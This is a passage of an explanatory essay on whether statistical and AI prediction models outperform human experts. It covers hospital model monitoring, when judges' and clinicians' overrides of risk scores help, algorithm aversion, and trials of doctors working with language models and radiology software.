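When a model's alerts help prevent the outcome it predicts, its measured accuracy can be heavily distorted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated alerts that led doctors to treat more patients. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the proportion of cases the model seemed to catch was about 40% too low, although the model had not changed. They propose estimating what would have happened without the extra treatment, but this works only if researchers have recorded everything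 that affects both who gets treated and how patients fare. A simpler check is to count how many patients without an alert fall ill, which remains useful if staff respond only to alerts, because the model then hasn't changed those patients' care.

### Whether experts last any better

Experts' accuracy can decline too. A doctor who moves from a suburban clinic to a cancer centre sees different patients, and one who trained 30 years ago may rely on patterns that newer treatments have changed. Doctors can also make their own predictions come true by giving up early on a patient. Hospitals seldom track how often their doctors are right, so a doctor's judgment could get worse for years without anyone noticing.

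Doctors working alone may do worse than a model that has become less accurate, so it makes sense to measure the doctors before withdrawing the model. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the new sepsis model's correct alerts typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the doctors' first orders, depending on the site. Models still need to be checked, however. A doctor who sees an unfamiliar disease may realise that past experience no longer applies, whereas a model will usually produce a score as if nothing had changed. Models are also much easier to check than doctors, since a hospital can run one on last month's patients and compare the results with last year's.

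### What adequate checking involves

Adequate checking has four parts:

1. **Local validation.** Before using the model, the hospital runs it on its own past patients, giving it only the information that would have been available at the time. It uses the results to choose its own threshold.
2. **A silent trial.** The model then runs on current patients without showing staff its scores. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models for surgical patients, explains that this can test whether data arrive in time, how many alerts there would be and how accurate the predictions are before they influence care.
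3. **Continued tracking of outcomes.** After launch, the hospital follows deaths and treatment as well as accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a trial that gives the model to some caregivers, chosen at random, and not to others. Comparing results before and after launch is easier, but other changes at the hospital could explain any difference.
4. **A condition for withdrawal.** The hospital decides in advance when it will stop using the model, for example if fewer than one alert in ten is right for three months, or on a fixed date unless a new test supports it.

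Setting the condition early helps because hospitals come to depend on their models. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but could not because the hospitals were relying on the alerts to care for patients. In August 2025, almost three years after the new version came out, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the old one.

Few published models have been through even the early steps of testing. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* (2025) cites a review of 152 machine-learning studies, 87% of which had tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. It also cites a review of 106 studies in primary care, only eight of which were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the test before collecting the cases. A model can be useful without a published test, but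 a hospital that relies on the literature will often have no independent evidence of how the model performs beyond its original data source.

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI do check it. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used it, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from ASTP, the federal government's health-technology office. Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of those hospitals had evaluated models for accuracy and 79% had monitored them after launch. The share that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy was lower, at 70.7%, up from 62.6% in 2023, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. The same study gives 58.1% for monitoring after launch, apparently also for all or most models.

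These are hospitals' own reports, and they don't show how good the checks were. A hospital that tracked only AUC could truthfully say that it monitored its models. A survey by UPMC (2026), a hospital group with its own platform for testing AI, found that health systems also disagree about what to measure. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that build their own models are more likely to test them locally, probably because they already have people with the skills. About a quarter of the hospitals in that study got all their models from the company that supplies their electronic records, and hospitals that rely on such models test them locally less often.

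## When people override a model, and whether they should

A court whose model is more accurate than its judges will benefit only if the model changes what the judges decide. The fifth premise is that the way people use a model preserves its gain in accuracy. Institutions that use a model as an adviser usually let their staff override its recommendations. They have good reason to, because every model leaves something out. But whether overrides improve decisions depends on which cases people choose to override.

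### The broken-leg case

In the full version of Meehl's example, which Grove and Meehl retell, an equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The researcher then learns that X broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to keep the prediction at 84%. Grove and Meehl also accept that although each decisive fact like this may be rare, there may be many different ones, and together they could affect a sizeable share of people.

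Even so, they think parole boards and admissions committees are usually wrong to compare their own exceptions to the broken leg. Anyone can check that X is wearing a hip cast, and everyone knows that someone in a hip cast probably won't go out that evening. If a parole board ignores a score because a prisoner seems to have had a religious conversion, it may be wrong about the conversion, and also about whether conversion makes people less likely to reoffend. This is why Meehl wanted a count of how often such exceptions prove right. Without one, experts will remember the times they corrected the formula's mistakes and forget the times they rejected a correct prediction.

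Some clinicians replied that they did not have to choose between the methods because they used both. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of an applicant to dental school. If an equation predicts that he will do well and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit and reject him, so it has to choose between the predictions.

### How often an override has to be right

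In a yes-or-no decision, overriding the model means choosing the opposite answer, so an override is right exactly when the model was wrong. Suppose people override n cases, and the model was wrong in a share w of them. Then:

change in correct decisions = n × w − n × (1 − w) = n × (2w − 1)

Overrides help on average only if the model was wrong in more than half of the cases that people overrode.

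Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and someone overrides 100 of its decisions at random. About 20 of those overrides will correct a mistake and 80 will spoil a correct decision, so accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. To improve accuracy, the person has to pick cases in which the model is wrong more than half the time, which is two and a half times its usual error rate. If the model were right 95% of the time, that threshold would be ten times its usual error rate.

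The one-half rule assumes both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a child-welfare agency thinks missing an abused child is nine times as bad as a needless visit, the reasoning used to set a threshold gives a different rule for each direction of override. Changing "no visit" to "visit" is worthwhile if more than 10% of the changed cases needed a visit, while changing "visit" to "no visit" is worthwhile only if more than 90% did not need one.

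Grove and Meehl also argue that if experts were usually right when they departed from a formula, they would beat it overall. In the studies they rarely do, so most of their departures must be mistakes. But as Grove and Meehl acknowledge, experts often disagree with a formula when they haven't noticed anything special. They may have weighed the same facts inconsistently, and these errors can hide a smaller number of good exceptions in the overall results.

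Suppose an expert disagrees with the same model in 200 of the 1,000 cases. In 20 of them, the expert has spotted a real "broken leg", a decisive fact the model lacks, and is right in 18. In the other 180, the expert has only weighed the facts inconsistently, and is right in 60.

| Which of the expert's disagreements stand | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| All 200 | 756 |
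| Only the 180 from uneven weighing | 740 |
| Only the 20 broken legs | 816 |

This expert does worse than the model overall, despite being excellent at spotting broken legs. Telling the expert to stop looking for exceptions, while changing nothing else, would lower the total from 756 to 740. The best policy is to follow the model in ordinary cases and override it only for broken legs. Grove and Meehl similarly recommended that experts accept that the formula usually does better and depart from it only for strong reasons. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

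### What happens when bail judges override a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the effect of judges' overrides in bail cases, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's algorithm added up points for age, earlier convictions, pending charges and similar factors. It recommended jail for the riskiest 16% of defendants and release for everyone else. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They made harsher decisions for 12% of the people it recommended releasing and more lenient ones for 54% of the people it recommended jailing.

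As in the New York research, the comparison held the release rate constant, this time at each judge's own rate. The researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to estimate how the people the judges had jailed would have behaved:

1. They took all defendants with scores below a given cutoff.
2. For each judge, they plotted the share of these defendants the judge released against the share of those released who missed court or were rearrested.
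3. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Many judges already released most people with low scores, so the line did not have to go far beyond the data.
4. They repeated this for other cutoffs, which gave the algorithm's results at different release rates.

The defendants the judges released missed court or were rearrested 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) more often than those the algorithm would have released. The earlier estimate that 90% of bail judges did worse than an algorithm comes from this comparison; the other 10% did better. About 69% of all the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

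By the same estimates, releasing everyone would have lowered the rate of missed court dates and rearrests among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%, a sign of how badly the judges chose. But because the judges released only 83% of defendants, releasing everyone would have raised the total number who missed court or were rearrested from about 13 to about 15 of every 100 defendants.

The share of judges who did worse than random could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all, and the share who beat the algorithm could be anywhere from close to zero to about one in five. The main finding, that overrides made predictions worse on average, is much more certain. It held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society.

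The city also gave its judges little chance to spot a broken leg. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was a video call that generally lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants and hear from both lawyers may override the score better. In the Public Safety Assessment trial, judges beat the score, though not at equal release rates.

Angelova and colleagues cite mixed evidence on other experts. Hiring managers who often override a test tend to make worse hires. When doctors departed from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, measurable differences between patients usually did not justify it. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less closely than other patients do, perhaps because they have more expertise.

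### What the better judges knew

To see what the better judges did differently, the researchers separated judges who had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm from all the others. The better group therefore includes judges whose results were unclear, as well as the 10% who beat the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar scores. Both groups also weighed the facts in the score in nearly the same way. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug and alcohol problems and finances, and less weight on race.

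Their decisions fit these answers. The better judges more often released people on conditions such as supervision or staying off drugs and alcohol, and set cash bail less often. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact helped much in predicting trouble. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, even though those factors did predict trouble.

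The researchers also trained a model to copy each group's decisions, much as Goldberg had done with his psychologists. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had, but the better judges outperformed theirs. This suggests that the better judges were using useful information that wasn't in the recorded facts.

The weaker judges also reacted more to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rates hardly changed. Across all the judges, the harsher decisions after such a case did not measurably reduce missed court dates or rearrests.

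### When judges have other aims, or want cover

Some overrides are disagreements about what a sentence is for, so they cannot be scored as predictions alone. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the Virginia sentencing tool mentioned earlier, a risk score that the state introduced in 2002 to help keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Judges followed its recommendation to divert someone to a lighter punishment in only 44% of cases. (Prosecutors also influenced these decisions, because many sentences came from plea agreements.)

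Many of the departures concerned age. The score added 13 points for being under 30 but only 9 for having been locked up five or more times as an adult. Young people do reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. After Virginia introduced the score, defendants under 23 became four percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the score, the increase would have been 15 percentage points.

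The score did influence sentences. People just above the cutoff for diversion received sentences about 23% longer than people just below it. But judges locked up as many nonviolent offenders as before, because they became harsher towards people with high scores as well as more lenient towards those with low ones. Reoffending did not reliably fall either. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac took as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful. The abstract of the published version (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) no longer mentions this decline, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

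Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have mistaken this kind of mercy for bad prediction. This is a fair criticism of sentencing studies, but it is less convincing for the mid-Atlantic city, where the law required bail judges to consider only risk. Angelova and colleagues also found that at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group the study examined by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge. Leniency towards young defendants would not produce that result.

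Discretion also has a drawback in Virginia. Racial disparities increased in the courts where the score had the most influence, though not measurably across the state as a whole. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards White defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Overrides can be merciful or discriminatory, and a court can tell which is more common only by examining them together.

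A recommendation can also change a decision without giving the judge new information about risk. Virginia used a separate score for sex offenders that could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac's explanation is that a low score gave judges political cover, because they could point to it if someone they treated leniently reoffended. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends can harm a judge far more than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

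Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found further evidence of this in Kentucky, where recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Judges there had been seeing risk scores without recommendations. In June 2011 they began to receive recommendations too, but only for defendants with scores below a cutoff, according to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a summary of the research in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous. This let Albright separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score.

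Her explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A recommendation might also show judges how much risk the state wants them to accept, which would be new information. In either case, a court that adds a recommendation to a score should expect the wording and the cutoff to affect who goes to jail.

The effect on Kentucky as a whole was much smaller. After the state made its risk assessment mandatory, the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). If judges had followed every recommendation, the rate would have risen by 37 percentage points. The two findings are compatible because Albright measured bail decisions in marginal cases, while the statewide figure covers all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. A recommendation can influence an undecided judge much more than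 one who has already made up their mind.

### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people reject a model's advice, especially after seeing it err, even though the model is more accurate than the alternative. Automation bias is the error of accepting a system's output when other available information shows it to be wrong.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named people's reluctance to rely on models in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, participants chose whether to tie their pay to a model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

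But in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that laypeople often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, in tasks such as forecasting how popular songs would be. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

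These findings are consistent if trust depends on the situation. Someone with no view of their own may accept a computer's estimate, while an expert who has just seen the model make an obvious mistake may reject it. Workload probably also matters, because accepting a recommendation is usually quicker than checking it.

The same reviewer can make both mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrides 10% of its recommendations at random. The reviewer rejects 80 correct recommendations and accepts 180 wrong ones. An agency could not tell from the override rate alone whether the reviewer trusted the model too much or too little. It would need to know the share of correct recommendations the reviewer rejected and the share of wrong ones the reviewer caught.

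An experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), suggests that reviewers can do even worse than this. Participants could choose advice from an algorithm or from an equally accurate person, and they chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time. They chose it more often if they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, so letting them make adjustments made the final decisions worse. This was an online prediction task that required no professional expertise, so the results may not apply to people who know their cases well.

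Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did much better. They use the risk score described earlier to help decide which hotline calls the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show them some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

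This is some of the best evidence for letting people override a model, because it comes from professionals doing their normal work. If the county had automated the decision, the fault would have directly affected which families it investigated. The workers could compare the score with the caller's account, whereas participants in a laboratory may have little except the advice itself. But the study shows only that workers can resist a miscalculated score, not that they improve on a correctly calculated one, which is harder.

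### Who should be able to override

An institution can forbid overrides, limit them, require people to record their reasons, or allow only people with a good record to make them. The studies above give some idea of each policy's benefits and drawbacks, but they do not test the policies against one another.

**No overrides.** Banning overrides removes noise. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions in the mid-Atlantic city, while keeping the judges' existing release rates, would have prevented about 300 missed court dates and new offences a year. But a ban also removes the protection that Allegheny's workers provided against faulty scores, and it makes the decision depend entirely on the outcome the model predicts. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, always following the score in Virginia would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people.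 A ban is easiest to defend when the predicted outcome is the only thing that matters, and when someone else checks the data and can correct mistakes.

**Limited overrides.** An agency can list the facts that justify an override, require a supervisor's approval, or allow overrides only within a certain range of scores. A hip cast would belong on such a list because anyone can verify it and its effect is obvious. Rambachan's simulations for New York suggest leaving judges more freedom in the middle of the risk range, because the model did best against them at the extremes. Allowing limited overrides may also make staff more willing to use a model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later set of experiments by Dietvorst and his colleagues, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

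Even when overrides are limited, they can go mostly in one direction. In the mid-Atlantic city, the officers who prepared the risk reports could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They recommended one in about 8% of cases, and nearly always to send the person to jail. A list of reasons for an override therefore needs to include reasons for leniency, or overrides will mostly make decisions harsher.

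**Recorded reasons.** Virginia's judges had to explain in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines, and about 80% of sentences stayed within them. Judges followed only 44% of recommendations for diversion, which they could ignore without explanation because the ordinary sentence still complied with the guidelines. This suggests that having to give a reason discourages departures, although the guidelines and the diversion advice differed in other ways too. Discouraging overrides is useful only if most of them are bad. A busy judge may also learn which phrases are acceptable and reuse them.

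Written reasons are more valuable if the court later checks them against outcomes. It could find, for example, that judges who released people because a treatment place was available were usually right, and that judges who cited a defendant's manner were usually wrong. Meehl asked for this count, but selective labels make it one-sided, because it can include only the overrides that led to release. Judges could then protect their records by jailing more people.

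A court could avoid this by randomly choosing a small share of the cases where the judge wants jail and the model recommends release, and following the model in those cases. The outcomes would show how often such overrides are needed. Few judges would accept this for people facing serious violent charges, but it might be acceptable for minor charges.

**Allowing overrides by people with a proven record** fits the finding that a minority of judges add something useful, and their success seems to be more than luck. When Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's performance in the first and second halves of their cases, the correlation was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. But the estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how well any one judge did.

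A judge whose overrides were right 55% of the time would look much like one who was guessing, because each judge makes too few overrides to rule out chance. The average judge in the study heard about 610 cases and made about 110 overrides in three and a half years. Even if the court could see how every override turned out, chance could move a judge's measured success rate by about nine percentage points in either direction. The court could see outcomes for only about half of them, which raises the margin to around 14 points. Grove and Meehl had raised a similar problem with studies of clinicians. When one clinician in a study equals or beats the formula, researchers have usually not tested whether that clinician would do so again on new cases.

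The best overriders would be easier to identify in a job with many decisions and quick, visible outcomes. Years of experience would be a poor substitute for a measured record, since experience did not predict which judges did well. Judges who had worked in law enforcement did worse, and no other characteristic predicted performance.

Angelova and colleagues also suggest adding the information that the best judges use to the algorithm. If officers recorded defendants' mental health, drug use and finances in a consistent form, a new version could use these facts in every case, including those before weaker judges. The city would have to test whether this improved the predictions and decide whether illness or poverty should count towards jailing someone. A good judge may use the same facts to find defendants a treatment place or to avoid setting bail they cannot pay.

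## Doctors working with diagnostic models

Researchers who study diagnosis can often avoid the problem of unseen outcomes that bail researchers face by using scans or written cases with known answers. They can give the same cases to doctors alone, a model, and doctors using the model, and compare the three scores.

These experiments may show only that doctors do better with the model than without it, or they may support the stronger claim of complementarity, which is that a person and a model together do better than either alone. Suppose doctors get 75% of cases right, a model gets 90%, and doctors who use the model get 85%. The model has helped the doctors, but a hospital that cared only about accuracy would have done better to follow the model alone.

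### When a pair does better than either alone

On average, experiments have not found that people and AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the paper measured gaps in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

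The average combines gains and losses, depending partly on which partner was better alone. Pairs did 0.46 better than people alone where people had been better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI had been better. The type of task also mattered. Pairs did 0.27 worse than the better partner when choosing between fixed options, and 0.19 better when creating something, such as a text or an image, though only 34 results concerned creative tasks, too few to rule out a true gain of zero. Neither result is encouraging for radiology, because deciding whether a scan shows cancer is a choice between fixed options, and the software will more often be the stronger partner as it improves.

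Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same procedure for spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. The last two columns below are estimates for cases in which only the person or only the AI would have been right working alone. These estimates assume that people and the AI make unrelated mistakes, which is only roughly true.

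| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Share of these cases people had to get right to match the better partner | Share they got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 69% | 60% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 61% | 86% |

People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong, while those who were good at identifying birds could correct many of the AI's mistakes and use its help to correct their own.

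With more practice, participants might have become better at judging when to rely on the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better when participants were told the outcome of each case. Explanations of the AI's reasoning were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. These findings are only suggestive because the experiments differed in other ways, but they fit Kahneman and Klein's view that people need feedback to develop intuitions worth trusting.

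Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI. People paired with AI did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of the two partners alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the studies didn't test the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Pairs did better in studies where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though something else about those studies may explain the difference.

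### Doctors with a chatbot

The best-known medical example, now historical, is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4, then a leading language model. The cases described real patients but had never been published, so the answers could not have been in the model's training data. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis, and the choice of next steps.

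The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources. The results were compatible with an effect anywhere from a loss of four points to a gain of eight. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and after statistical adjustment it scored 16 points above the doctors without it. So the doctors with GPT-4 had access to much better answers than their own, but scored only slightly higher than the doctors without it.

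The 16 points are a rough estimate, with a plausible range of 2 to 30, because the model answered each of the six cases only three times. The researchers had also refined the wording of their request to the model, while 58% of the doctors had never used such tools or used them less than once a month, so many may not have known what to ask.

A later trial changed how doctors and the model worked together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, recruited 70 clinicians between December 2024 and January 2025. They used the same cases and scoring scheme, and again used GPT-4, without any further training. But they gave it a long set of instructions that led every doctor through the same steps:

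1. The doctor pastes the whole case into the system. In one group, the doctor has already written down diagnoses and next steps, and pastes those in as well.
2. The model produces its own list of five possible diagnoses and seven next steps.
3. The model compares its assessment with the doctor's, marks where they agree and disagree, and comments on the evidence for each diagnosis. Doctors in the group that saw the model's answer first could ask for this comparison afterwards.
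4. The doctor can question the model, and then submits final answers.

Doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 85%, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using only the usual resources. The model alone averaged 87%. (The trial's abstract gives 90%, which seems to be the median.) Doctors who used the model gained far more from it than those in the earlier trial and were no longer clearly behind the model alone, but they did not beat it.

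It is uncertain how much of the gain came from the new procedure. The 75% is the second-opinion group's score on its own first answers. Those doctors then looked at each case again, which might have raised their scores slightly even without a model. No group used ordinary ChatGPT for comparison. The doctors also had more experience with generative AI, with 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. But a better model is unlikely to explain the improvement, because GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials.

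The model sometimes made doctors' answers worse. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%).

The doctors also influenced the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received them beforehand and 3% of the time when it had not, even though it was instructed to disregard the doctor's answers while forming its own. A second opinion that repeats the first gives false reassurance. If doctors see the model's answer first, however, they may stop looking for other diagnoses. A hospital could reduce both risks by sending the model only the case and withholding its answer until the doctor has written their own.

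### A stronger model and 76 emergency patients

The doctors in these trials used a model from 2023. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested two later OpenAI models, o1-preview on written cases and o1 on emergency patients. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the published version dropped "superhuman." The preprint gives the models' release dates as September and December 2024, so both were more than a year old when the study came out in *Science*.

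Five of the six experiments used written cases. On 143 published puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities in 78% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On five cases about how to manage a patient, the model's median score was 89%. Doctors using GPT-4 had scored 41% on the same five cases, and doctors using the usual resources had scored 34%.

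On the six cases from Goh's trial, o1-preview scored 97% and doctors without a model scored 74%, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. The model was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss. In several of these comparisons, the doctors' scores came from earlier studies, so different people may have graded the doctors and the model.

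The sixth experiment used the records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. The model and two experienced physicians each read every record as it stood at three points in the visit and listed the likely diagnoses each time. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from a model. The figures show how often a list contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

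| Point in the visit | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is stronger evidence than teaching cases provide, because the text came from the hospital's records. The physicians and the model also had the same information, as in Meehl's comparisons. But two physicians at one hospital can't represent the profession, and the graders gave a list exactly the same score only 54% of the time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that the study has no analysis of which patients the model gets wrong. Its mistakes might be concentrated among older people, for example, or people who don't speak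 English.

Brodeur and colleagues list further limits of their study. It tested only text, whereas doctors also use what they see and hear. It covered only internal and emergency medicine, and only six of the dozens of tasks that make up clinical reasoning. It tested the model without a doctor using it. Emergency doctors also often have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient before anyone knows the diagnosis. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and ask for prospective trials in patient care.

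### From a correct list to better care

Some medical tasks are close to those in Meehl's comparisons, where the facts were fixed and there were a few possible outcomes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a trial of software that screened 900 people with diabetes for a common eye disease. The software had to answer one question, and no specialist checked its work. It detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of those who did not.

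Open-ended diagnosis differs from the prediction tasks Meehl reviewed. It may have hundreds of possible answers. The doctor has to decide what to ask, examine and test, and each result affects what is worth doing next. Often no later event settles who was right, so researchers rely on other doctors to grade the answers. Meehl's evidence therefore gave no reason to expect a model to beat doctors at open-ended diagnosis, and the Boston result is a new finding that needs its own support.

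A written case also leaves out much of the work of diagnosis. If a patient's notes mention that her chest pain gets worse when she lies flat, somebody thought to ask her about it. The model then benefits from that question, much as the sepsis model benefited from doctors' suspicions. Narang (2026) interviewed Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers on the Boston study, for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* Rodman said that models are very good at using information a physician has collected, but poor at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining a patient or noticing hesitation in a patient's voice.

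The scoring can also make an answer look more useful than it would be on a ward. A list gets credit if the right diagnosis appears anywhere on it, and wrong entries lower the score little or not at all. In a hospital, each wrong entry may lead to a scan, a false alarm or a drug that the patient did not need. Published puzzles are also cases that someone eventually solved, whereas many patients recover or go home without a firm diagnosis.

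A correct diagnosis helps only if it changes what happens to the patient. In Boston, the model's lead over the first physician shrank from about 12 points at triage to about 3 at admission. By admission, then, this physician had also diagnosed many of the patients whom only the model had diagnosed at triage, so the model's main advantage over that physician was speed. An earlier diagnosis could save someone with a torn aorta, but it makes little difference to someone whose treatment can wait a few hours.

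A randomised trial could test this by comparing deaths, delays in treatment and unnecessary tests between emergency teams with and without the model's opinion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports a randomised study in which a model made suggestions aloud while doctors were still gathering information. This is closer to practice than a test on finished cases, but the consultations were simulated, and the study found signs that doctors relied on the model too much. Rodman thinks the most obvious use is to catch mistakes early, by having a model flag cases in which a doctor seems to be going wrong. The doctor would still be in charge of collecting the facts, and a trial could count the real errors caught and the false alarms.

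### Dividing the work in radiology

Radiologists have used diagnostic software for longer, and their experience shows how hard it is to combine a model's predictions with their own judgment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and his colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a model's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made their readings more accurate, but the predictions did not consistently help.

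Agarwal's team compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence according to the laws of probability. The radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image. Suppose 10% of similar patients have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the chance to 40%. The radiologist estimates 40% from the shadow, and the model gives 40% based on the same shadow. The chance is still 40%, because the model has added no new evidence. Someone who counted its prediction as new evidence would raise the odds by the same factor again and arrive at 80%.

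Agarwal and his colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a case should usually go to either a radiologist or the model, and rarely to a radiologist with the model's help.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, divided the work similarly but kept a radiologist on every case. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the normal reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one assisted by software. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

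Sánchez reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 5.0 in the normal group, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. This drop suggests that only just over a tenth of the software group's mammograms went to two readers.

Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if those cancers would have caused harm if left undetected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. It counts interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did, since the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. But that range includes the possibility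 of no change, so the AusDoc headline claims more than the trial showed.

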